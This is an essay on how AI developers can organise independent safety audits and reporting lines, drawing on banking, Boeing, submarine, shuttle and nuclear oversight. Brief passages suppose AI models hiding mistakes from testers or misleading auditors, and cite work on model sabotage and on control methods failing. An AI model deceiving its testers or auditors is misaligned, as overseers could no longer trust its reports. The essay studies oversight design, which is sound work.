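Many companies audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at about 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the annual audit for decision-making and stable systems, and auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months or after a serious incident. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks. Software could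 also check logs and access controls continuously.

More frequent audits take safety staff away from their own work, and even a rapid review takes about half the time between releases. Automated checks save staff time, but someone has to check the software that runs them.

The audit plan can also go out of date before anyone carries it out. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI performed most of the tasks. Auditors following a plan from August might have spent the autumn focused on attacks directed closely by people.

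Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to manage risk, and sharing them with auditors does little harm. Written procedures show whether its controls are sensibly designed, but could also help an attacker get round those controls. Interviews, incident records and internal messages show what people actually do. Logs, test results and the model's files give direct evidence of how the technology behaves, but leaking them could do the most damage.

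To reduce that danger, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, only under supervision and for a limited time. If auditors can't see enough, Gomez and colleagues want them to state that they offer only limited assurance and say what evidence was missing.

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors show that the most secret material is not always the hardest to obtain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models. But the assessors can't read internal messages, which are among the best evidence of how staff respond to a warning. Fear of technology theft does not fully explain this restriction, though OpenAI could have other good reasons for it, since messages may contain personal or legally protected information.

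### Schuett's objections to his own proposal

Schuett expects executives and researchers to find auditors annoying, especially if the auditors might expose faults in their work. Audits could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods. Fixing those flaws and repeating the tests might have taken several more weeks or months.

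He replies that a delay can serve the company's own interests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes at once, and Alphabet's shareholders bore the loss. People outside the company would bear most of the harm from a biological attack, and the developer might never pay for it. Directors who accept audits only when the audits save the company money would therefore accept too few.

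He also accepts that senior managers can capture an internal audit team even if it reports to the board. He proposes adding outside auditors, independent testers who try to break the company's safeguards, and ethics boards. These outsiders help most if they can report directly to the board, since a captured audit team could otherwise tone down their findings.

The benefits of internal audit depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find faults. Schuett suggests easing the shortage of qualified people by training professional auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. A company could fill the gap faster by recruiting from its own safety teams, but if those recruits had to wait before auditing their former work, they could not at first review the controls they know best.

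Schuett also expects AI tools to help the auditors. But auditors who used their employer's own model would have to consider whether it could mislead them, which is one of the dangers they are supposed to investigate.

Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which is plausible but untested at AI developers. Researchers have measured the effects of reporting lines in banks, and he suggests that similar studies could begin once a developer has set up an audit team.

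### What a company can combine

Larkfield, the invented developer, could use all three designs. It could place safety researchers in the team that trains its models, give the evaluators a separate head and a set of secret test prompts, and have auditors under the board check the evaluators' work. Anthropic already has parts of this arrangement. It has an internal team tasked with demonstrating how its methods for controlling models could fail, and it paired its own analysis of sabotage with METR's review.

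OpenAI has both safety teams inside research and a board-level Safety and Security Committee. One of the committee's first tasks in 2024 was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Such a review resembles an audit of the company's decisions, but CEO Sam Altman was still on the committee when the review began. A board committee needs its own staff or auditors to check what executives tell it without relying on their help.

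The designs differ on who appraises a safety researcher. Suppose a researcher spends a year in Larkfield's training team. The research lead knows how good her work was, but if he decides her bonus, she has a reason to keep quiet about a problem that would delay his model. She can speak more freely if the head of evaluation decides it, but he has hardly seen her work and may overlook good work that only the researchers noticed.

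Larkfield could ask the research lead for written comments and leave the decision to the head of evaluation. This is probably the best compromise, but it loses some of the benefits of integration, because the researcher would not fully belong to the team she works in and her colleagues might tell her less.

The designs also differ in who must approve a release. If one executive runs both research and safety and approves releases alone, the decision is quick and everyone knows who made it. If a separate head of safety must also approve, she can stop the release, and Larkfield will spend more time on disputes. Adding auditors does not remove this choice, because auditors take no part in release decisions. Larkfield has to decide in advance whether a refusal from its safety staff stops a release or is only recorded as advice.

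### When a second channel helps

Combining designs can give a warning more than one route to the board. This helps more if the routes are really separate, as a hypothetical example illustrates.

An engineer at Larkfield notices that a model hides its mistakes from testers. Her warning must pass three managers before it reaches the board, and each manager forwards 80% of the warnings he receives. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An honest manager may fail to forward a warning because he is busy or assumes that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

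Larkfield then opens a second channel through three different managers who are just as reliable, and the engineer uses both. Each channel fails about 49% of the time, so both fail about 24% (0.49 × 0.49). The chance that the board hears the warning rises to 76%.

If both channels end at the same executive, a warning has an 87% chance of reaching him by at least one route. If he forwards 80% of the warnings he receives, as the others do, 70% of all warnings get through. If he dislikes bad news and forwards only 20%, that falls to 17%. It would be 13% with a single channel ending at him, so the second channel adds almost nothing. If he still forwarded only 20% but controlled just one of two separate channels, 57% of warnings would get through.

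| Route to the board | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| One channel with three managers | 51% |
| Two fully separate channels | 76% |
| Two channels ending at one executive, who forwards 80% | 70% |
| Two channels ending at one executive, who forwards 20% | 17% |
| Two separate channels, with one executive who forwards 20% in one of them | 57% |

The calculation also assumes that managers in different channels decide independently. If they all believe that the tests exaggerate the danger, they will tend to drop the same warnings. Two channels would then do little better than one, even if they share no managers. A second channel needs people with different incentives and, ideally, their own access to the evidence.

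Shorter channels also help. If the engineer could go to an auditor who reported directly to the board and passed on 80% of warnings, that route alone would work better than two separate channels of three managers each. Combined with the original channel, it would raise the chance of a warning reaching the board to 90%. This is a good reason to give auditors a direct line, provided they can tell serious warnings from trivial ones, because directors who received every complaint might soon stop reading them.

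A board can test its two reporting channels by tracing a few past warnings through each and looking for anyone involved in both. If Larkfield's chief lawyer, who already edits the Release Assurance Office's papers, also decided which staff complaints the directors saw, the complaints line would add much less protection than it seemed to.

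## What does corporate compliance show about reporting lines, pay and careers?

A compliance unit that reports directly to the board should be able to raise warnings that managers would rather not pass on. Researchers have tested this idea mainly in banks, where a chief risk officer oversees the risks of lending and trading. Banks with powerful risk officers generally did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008 than others, but it is less clear that the risk officers were the reason.

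### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets. They scored each bank on six measures for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

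The measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, a clear but not extreme difference, the fall in the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. That would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

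The score doesn't measure whom the risk officer answered to, so these results support the value of rank, pay and an attentive board more than any particular reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. Neither had a clear relation to the size of the worst falls once they compared each bank with itself over time. They also had to estimate the risk officer's pay in about four-fifths of the records, because companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives and the risk officer was not among them.

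Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how banks organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less.

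Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no clear difference. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often, and it took an estimated six or seven meetings a year to make up the gap.

The differences between reporting lines are large but come from very few banks. Aebi and colleagues started with 372 banks and found reporting-line details for only 85. The risk officer reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result. Share returns also measure how well shareholders did, which is not quite the same as how much danger a bank created for everyone else.

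### Cautious banks may choose powerful risk officers

A cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Its results will then look good even if the risk officer has no effect. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the banks themselves chose whether to promote their risk officers.

Suppose that ten cautious banks lose 3% on their worst days and ten aggressive banks lose 6%, whatever their risk officers do. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the aggressive banks have a powerful risk officer. The ten banks with powerful risk officers lose 3.6% on average, and the other ten lose 5.4%. Someone who saw only those averages might credit the risk officers with the whole difference.

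Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that a bank's attitude to risk lasts a long time and influences both its controls and its losses. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had good reason to strengthen their controls more than other banks did, but they did not, and their scores for those controls stayed lower in later years.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any trait that stays constant, and higher scores were still linked to smaller losses. But a bank's attitude to risk can change. New executives might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the risk officer would again get credit for the executives' caution.

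To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size made to their controls after 1998. If those banks strengthened their controls, the bank in question probably came under similar pressure, whatever its own executives wanted. A higher predicted score also went with smaller losses. A further test, which allowed for the possibility that a bank's past losses had shaped both its controls and its current risk, gave a similar result.

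The prediction method works only if the other banks' changes affected a bank's risk solely through that bank's own controls. This is hard to guarantee because banks of similar size often face the same supervisors and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

Aebi and colleagues recorded banks' reporting lines before the crisis, so they could rule out that losses in the crisis had caused banks to change them. But they found no valid way to rule out that a cautious culture had shaped both the reporting lines and the returns.

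### When a law required risk officers

A law that requires banks to appoint risk officers allows a better test, because banks must then have one whether or not they are cautious. In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

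Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared large banks that lacked these arrangements in 2010 with large banks that already had them. If the arrangements reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to adopt them. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with slightly smaller banks that the law did not cover. They could not make the same comparison for risk officers in their final analysis because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold.

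They found no reduction in risk that they could attribute to the committees or the risk officers. Their later summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), covers 120 variations of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, about what chance alone could produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

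This result does not refute the earlier one, since a bank can appoint a risk officer and give him no power. Dodd-Frank requires the officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether he did so in practice. The banks they examined adopted the required arrangements only after Congress acted, so their executives may have had little interest in listening to the new officer.

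But reluctant companies matter most to anyone writing rules for AI developers. A law that only required each developer to name a head of safety could easily achieve as little as this part of Dodd-Frank did.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe two less encouraging studies. Hines and Peters studied financial companies that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and judged the effect largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that after banks hired a chief risk officer, they took more risk with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take chances after doing something responsible. An AI developer's executives might similarly worry less about a model once they know a safety team exists.

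### Pay and the next job

The research on pay mostly concerns how much risk managers earn. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which found that borrowers defaulted less often at mortgage lenders where the risk manager's pay was higher relative to the total for the five best-paid executives. High pay may attract better risk managers, or it may simply show that the chief executive already takes them seriously. Comparable work on compliance officers seems scarce.

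Who sets a risk officer's pay also matters more for independence than the amount. A well-paid officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive has more to lose from arguing with that executive than a badly paid one. None of these studies separates the effect of the amount from the effect of who sets it.

Career prospects can also influence internal auditors. Most Fortune 500 companies regularly move internal auditors into management jobs, according to an Institute of Internal Auditors report cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015). An auditor who hopes to join a division soon has a reason not to embarrass its managers.

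Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of audit and two chairs of board audit committees about rotating auditors, then tested what they heard against company records. They found worse financial reporting at companies that rotated their auditors than at those that did not. But companies that rotate auditors may differ in other ways, and auditors who soon move on have less experience as well as divided loyalties.

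Christ and colleagues found that stable leadership of the audit team, oversight by the board's audit committee, and direction from management reduced the harm. The benefit of management direction suggests that inexperience was part of the problem, because more direction would hardly help if auditors were only trying to please managers.

Rotating the head of audit creates a more serious conflict, because she may have worked for the finance chief and may do so again. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards that the IIA recommends. The board's audit committee should help choose the head of audit and look closely at how she audits the area she came from and expects to return to. If possible, she should also report to someone outside that area.

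Outside auditors can have the same problem. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* describes research on audit firm partners who formally report that a client's financial controls are inadequate. The researchers warn that the career consequences for these partners could discourage further reports, even justified ones.

AI developers could adapt the IIA's safeguards. People who test models often have the skills to build them, and many will eventually want a research job. Larkfield could let its evaluators move into research, but require someone outside the research division to approve each move and bar evaluators from testing the work of a team they have applied to join. A ban on moving would be simpler, but good researchers might then refuse to become evaluators.

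### What American prosecutors ask

Prosecutors have to assess a company's compliance function when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to start by asking whether the compliance programme is well designed, applied in good faith, and effective in practice. To judge good faith, they ask whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively".

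Prosecutors compare compliance staff with those in other important departments in rank, pay, resources and access to decision-makers, and ask how often compliance staff leave. They also ask whether these staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet the directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. An early version of these questions, from the U.S. Department of Justice's fraud section, was much the same and also covered who decided compliance officers' bonuses, hiring and dismissal.

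The 2024 version also asks whether a company puts far more technology and resources into finding business opportunities than into detecting risks. At an AI developer, a prosecutor could compare the computing power used to train models with that used for safety tests. OpenAI would find the question about turnover awkward because its Preparedness team changed leaders so often.

These questions fit the evidence from banks fairly well, because they concern how much influence a compliance officer has, not just whether the company employs one. However, the department has no fixed formula. Prosecutors also ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and a company could release a dangerous model without committing one.

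Judges use the federal Sentencing Guidelines when they fine a convicted company, and a company with an effective compliance programme can get a lower fine. Under the guidelines, whoever runs the programme from day to day should have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.

The company can lose that reduction if senior executives took part in the crime. To keep it in that case, the company must have given the head of compliance explicit authority to speak to the board in person, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about the programme. The company must also have discovered the offence before outsiders did and reported it promptly, and the head of compliance must not have been involved. The rule therefore gives companies a financial reason to let the head of compliance reach the board without going through the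 chief executive, before anything goes wrong.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Some Boeing employees had much stronger formal authority than most compliance officers have, but Boeing still put them under pressure. An American manufacturer can't deliver an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts that the aircraft meets safety standards. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf.

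The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. In 2009 it let Boeing run the work through a unit inside the company. Boeing then chose, managed and paid the unit's members. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. The US House transportation committee investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

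The committee had obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the unit members who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, not how many people gave in to the pressure. But Boeing had the results about two years before the first crash, and pressure felt by more than a third of respondents in a safety unit is a problem whether or not they resist it.

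The committee also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some members of the unit knew about the test and did not tell the FAA. They had a direct connection to the regulator, so lack of access does not explain their silence. Fear may explain it, but they may also have assumed that the company had solved the problem or that telling the FAA was someone else's job.

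In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve new members of the unit and made it illegal for Boeing supervisors to interfere with their work. Congress also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture.

In February 2024, the review panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers on safety, according to Koenig (2024) of the Associated Press. The panel also found that constant changes to training and procedures had left employees confused. Many interviewees doubted that they could raise a problem without retaliation. They included members of the certification unit, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2024), a British charity.

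According to the panel's report to the FAA, Boeing had reorganised the management of the unit, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or punish them. But the company could still retaliate through their salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. Such retaliation is hard to police, because a manager who gives an engineer a small pay rise after she delays a delivery can always point to some other weakness in her work.

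In a September 2024 update to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA said it was tracking each one until completion.

A year later, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX, which the member had already found did not meet the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged pressure came about three years after Congress banned such interference, so the ban had not been enough to stop it. The proposed fine was small for a company of Boeing's size, at less than the price of a single airliner.

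The FAA nevertheless began to trust Boeing with more of the work again. In 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken over that task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA would alternate weeks, which is a sensible precaution because the agency can compare the faults its own inspectors find with those that Boeing's employees report.

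### How an AI safety reviewer compares

A safety reviewer at an AI developer also depends on her employer for pay and promotion, and usually has less protection than Boeing's certifiers. The table compares those certifiers with the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group under the company's 2025 framework.

| Question | Boeing's certification unit | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
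| Who appoints its members? | Boeing selects them, and the FAA approves new ones. | OpenAI's executives appoint them for one year. |
| Who pays them? | Boeing | OpenAI |
| Who receives their findings? | Boeing and the FAA | OpenAI's executives, from whom the board's safety committee can require reports |
| What happens if they refuse to approve something? | Boeing lacks an approval that it legally needs. | The executives can go ahead anyway. |

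The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that no American regulator has to certify an AI model before its developer sells it. Boeing can press a certifier to sign, but it needs a signature from her, a colleague or the FAA. An executive at an AI developer needs no such signature, so he can overrule a safety reviewer he disagrees with. That may spare the reviewer some pressure, since nobody needs her to agree, but it makes her objection easier to ignore.

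Many AI reviewers could find another job more easily than an engineer who specialises in certifying airliners, because other developers and research groups want their skills. This should make them more willing to object, but it could also mean that the people most willing to object are the first to leave.

Boeing's certifiers also work with detailed written standards that engineers have refined over decades. If a certifier says that a part fails a standard, another engineer can often check whether she is right. Standards for AI models are newer and leave more to judgement. At Larkfield, for example, no established rule could settle how much an amateur attacker would know. On a question like that, a manager can press for a favourable answer without asking anyone to break a rule, and the reviewer would struggle to prove afterwards that he had done more than disagree with her.

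## What do submarines, spaceflight and nuclear safeguards show about independent checks?

The US Navy separates safety checks from delivery schedules more thoroughly than Boeing does. Under its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, the manager who has to deliver a submarine on time can't waive the safety requirements, and inspectors who don't work for that manager check the submarine before it goes to sea.

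### How the Navy divides authority over a submarine

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod on 10 April 1963, and all 129 people aboard died. A seawater pipe probably broke and flooded the engine room, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), from the submarine builder Electric Boat, also lists failures in how people worked, including poor quality assurance, departures from the design, missing approvals and schedule pressure.

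The Navy set up SUBSAFE two months later. The programme covers the hull and the systems that keep seawater out or help a flooding submarine recover. *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, a presentation by Rear Admiral Duryea, describes authority for certifying a submarine as divided among three parties.

| Party | Main job | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Delivers the submarine on time and within budget | Can hold up the work, but can't approve a departure from the safety requirements alone |
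| Technical authority | Sets the technical requirements | Any departure from them |
| Compliance verifiers | Check the work and its records against the requirements | Any departure from the requirements, and the certificate itself if an audit goes badly |

Suppose a shipyard can't find the inspection record for a weld on a seawater pipe a week before sea trials. The programme manager may be confident the weld is sound, but she can't accept it unless the technical authority and the compliance verifiers both agree. If either refuses, the shipyard must inspect the weld again, even if that delays the trials.

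The U.S. Navy audits each submarine before it allows sea trials or unrestricted operations. It also audits the shipyards' policies and practices, which can reveal a bad habit before it affects several submarines. Duryea's reasons for so much checking include cost and schedule pressures and the risk of honest mistakes, since "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice". Checking for honest mistakes probably makes the inspections easier to accept, because an inspector who asks for a record isn't accusing anyone.

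The verifiers rely heavily on records, which can be false. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls at least 240 times. A colleague eventually noticed the altered results. The verifiers' independence from the programme manager was little help while they relied on the foundry's own figures.

The Navy has also had to repair the programme. In testimony published by SpaceRef, it said reviews had found a lax attitude towards whether submarines matched their approved designs. One lesson it drew was that safety and quality staff need enough authority and freedom from external pressure.

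The Navy counts 16 submarines lost to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

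NASA had safety staff at its headquarters and at its spaceflight centres, but the shuttle programme bought their services. The programme's managers therefore decided how much safety work to pay for, and the safety staff depended on those managers for their livelihoods. At Kennedy Space Center, the safety and quality staff belonged to the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch.

One official at Johnson Space Center headed the centre's shuttle safety division, advised the shuttle programme on safety, and represented headquarters at important reviews. They also ran the pre-launch review used to report safety concerns to headquarters, and so had to judge their own work. NASA's organisation chart showed checks at three levels, but all of them depended on this official.

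The safety staff also could not do their own detailed analyses. The Board wrote that the staff had to either approve the engineers' work as it stood or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for images of the damaged wing. Shuttle managers refused because they did not think the images were necessary. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Board said NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since a safety organisation should ask for proof that a flight is safe.

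The engineers presented their analysis on the morning of 24 January. An hour later, a manager summarised it aloud, without the charts, for the team in charge of the mission. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam debris and where it had hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, concluded that the damage would mean only repairs after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the meeting's official minutes did not mention the foam.

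Two days later, one of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote that the meeting had probably given Ham the impression that the analysis was complete, when one serious case was still open. Safety staff took part in both the engineers' team and the mission team but were largely silent in both.

Independence alone might not have saved the crew. The engineers, including Rocha, had concluded from their limited analysis that the shuttle could land safely. They had used a computer model called Crater on a piece of foam 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. A more independent safety office with the same model could have made the same mistake. But an office with its own budget and authority could have ordered the images, or fired foam at a wing panel, as the Board did after the accident.

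### Warnings that NASA had already received

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give its head that authority, and elsewhere in the agency, programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA had not introduced it by the time of the Columbia accident.

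A 1999 review again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed that approving a launch should require "three keys", held by NASA, the contractor that operated the shuttle, and an independent safety group. The Board did not think this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent group needed the power to stop launch preparations.

A NASA team had also been studying the Navy's submarine programme. In December 2002, the month before Columbia took off, the team reported that the Navy granted few waivers and verified compliance separately from programme management (*NNBE Interim Report*, 2002). NASA's managers had a good description of a stronger system, but adopting it would have taken some control away from the shuttle programme.

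The Board made the same comparison after the accident. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, costs, technical requirements and waivers. It tracked 5,396 hazards, put 4,222 in the most serious class, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. In the Navy, a programme manager under pressure to deliver must persuade two other organisations before departing from a requirement.

The Board also admired Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its director serves for at least eight years, far longer than any recent head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. Leaders at Naval Reactors ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must examine it critically themselves.

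Naval Reactors makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than leaving it solely to a separate office that oversees them. An AI developer deciding whether to put safety staff inside or outside research could do something similar. Expert engineers who work closely with the researchers could set the safety requirements, provided that nobody with a launch date to meet controls their budget or can waive those requirements.

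The Board recommended something similar for NASA: a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to grant waivers. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. A month before the Board reported, the *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), from NASA's own study of the Navy, had listed larger roles for independent technical and safety organisations among the options to consider.

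### What so few accidents can prove

Two of the shuttle's first 113 flights, or about 1.8%, ended in fatal accidents (Defense Daily, *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*). After the Columbia accident, NASA flew 22 more missions before retiring the shuttle, and all of them landed safely.

The shuttle's 22 safe flights after Columbia are too few to show that the reforms reduced the risk. If the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA would have needed 168 safe flights in a row before the chance of such a run at the old rate fell below 5%. The shuttle had also flown safely 87 times between Challenger and Columbia, while successive reviewers said that NASA's safety staff lacked independence.

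The submarine record is stronger. A fall from one loss every three years to one in more than sixty years is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE was not the only change. Many of the submarines lost before 1963 were small, early diesel boats, and the Navy has since improved its hulls, navigation and training. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, it lost one submarine after a battery fire, another after a collision, and then Thresher. Only Thresher sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE mainly addresses, and one accident is too few to reliably estimate how often such failures sank submarines before the program.

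Scorpion is awkward too. The Navy believes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss, but experts still disagree about why it sank.

The Board's third example involves more events. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, sends the Air Force a letter before each launch stating whether it has verified that the rocket is ready. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with this check failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. Other differences may explain some of this gap, since the Air Force may also buy more proven rockets and pay more for testing. This selection problem also complicates the research on banks.

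An accident investigation gives better evidence about how a check fails than about how often it fails. The emails and transcripts from Columbia's last flight show engineers' doubts becoming weaker at each step on the way to the people who could act on them. But investigators rarely study safe flights as closely, and the same weak checks may have worked well enough on many of them.

### A nuclear rule on independence, and Davis-Besse

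American nuclear plants have had a written rule on independence since 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires each operator to have a quality assurance programme, with staff who check safety-related work. The first criterion in the NRC's *Appendix B to Part 50* requires these staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

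Quality staff must be free to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out, and they must have direct access to the managers they need. Operators may organise themselves as they choose, as long as the staff have this freedom. Operators must also find the cause of any significant fault, and auditors may not audit areas they are directly responsible for. But the quality staff still work for the operator, and the managers of an audited area review the audit's results.

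The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was subject to this rule. The cooling water in its reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from overheating.

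The corrosion had developed over years and left signs. Rust-coloured deposits covered part of the lid during the 2000 refuelling shutdown. Rust also kept clogging the filters of air monitors in the reactor building. The operator, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Staff attributed the deposits to known leaks from joints above the lid, a plausible explanation that led them to stop looking for another source.

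The plant's quality staff did not overturn that explanation. Criterion I would have helped an inspector who suspected a hole in the lid and feared the consequences of saying so. It was less useful when almost everyone believed they already knew where the acid came from. The requirement to establish the cause of a significant fault was more relevant, but somebody first had to recognise that the deposits were significant.

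The regulator did not make up for the failure inside the plant. In 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect for cracks around the lid by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown in the spring, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the financial cost to FirstEnergy, even though it did not employ or pay anyone at the plant.

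The NRC had also based its decision on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections. Juries later convicted two former employees.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a simpler set of quality criteria as an optional alternative to the rule, which would also remove its oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The foundry in Tacoma is a reason to be careful about removing that oversight. The NRC is also short of experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

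### How nuclear safeguards test the books

The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own inspections. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect anyone diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to weapons. They are designed for the possibility that the operator is lying, perhaps with its government's help.

The first layer of nuclear safeguards is the operator's own records of how much nuclear material it receives, ships and stores. The second is a national accounting system, in which the government collects and checks these records and reports the totals. The third is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the reports with the plant's books and the material itself. Vetting and two-person rules help stop employees from stealing material, while accounting shows whether any is missing.

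An inspector begins with a material balance, which works like a bank statement. The figures below are for an invented plant over one accounting period.

| Item | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100.0 |
| Receipts | + 20.0 |
| Shipments | − 15.0 |
| Stock that should remain | 105.0 |
| Measured closing stock | 104.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.8 |

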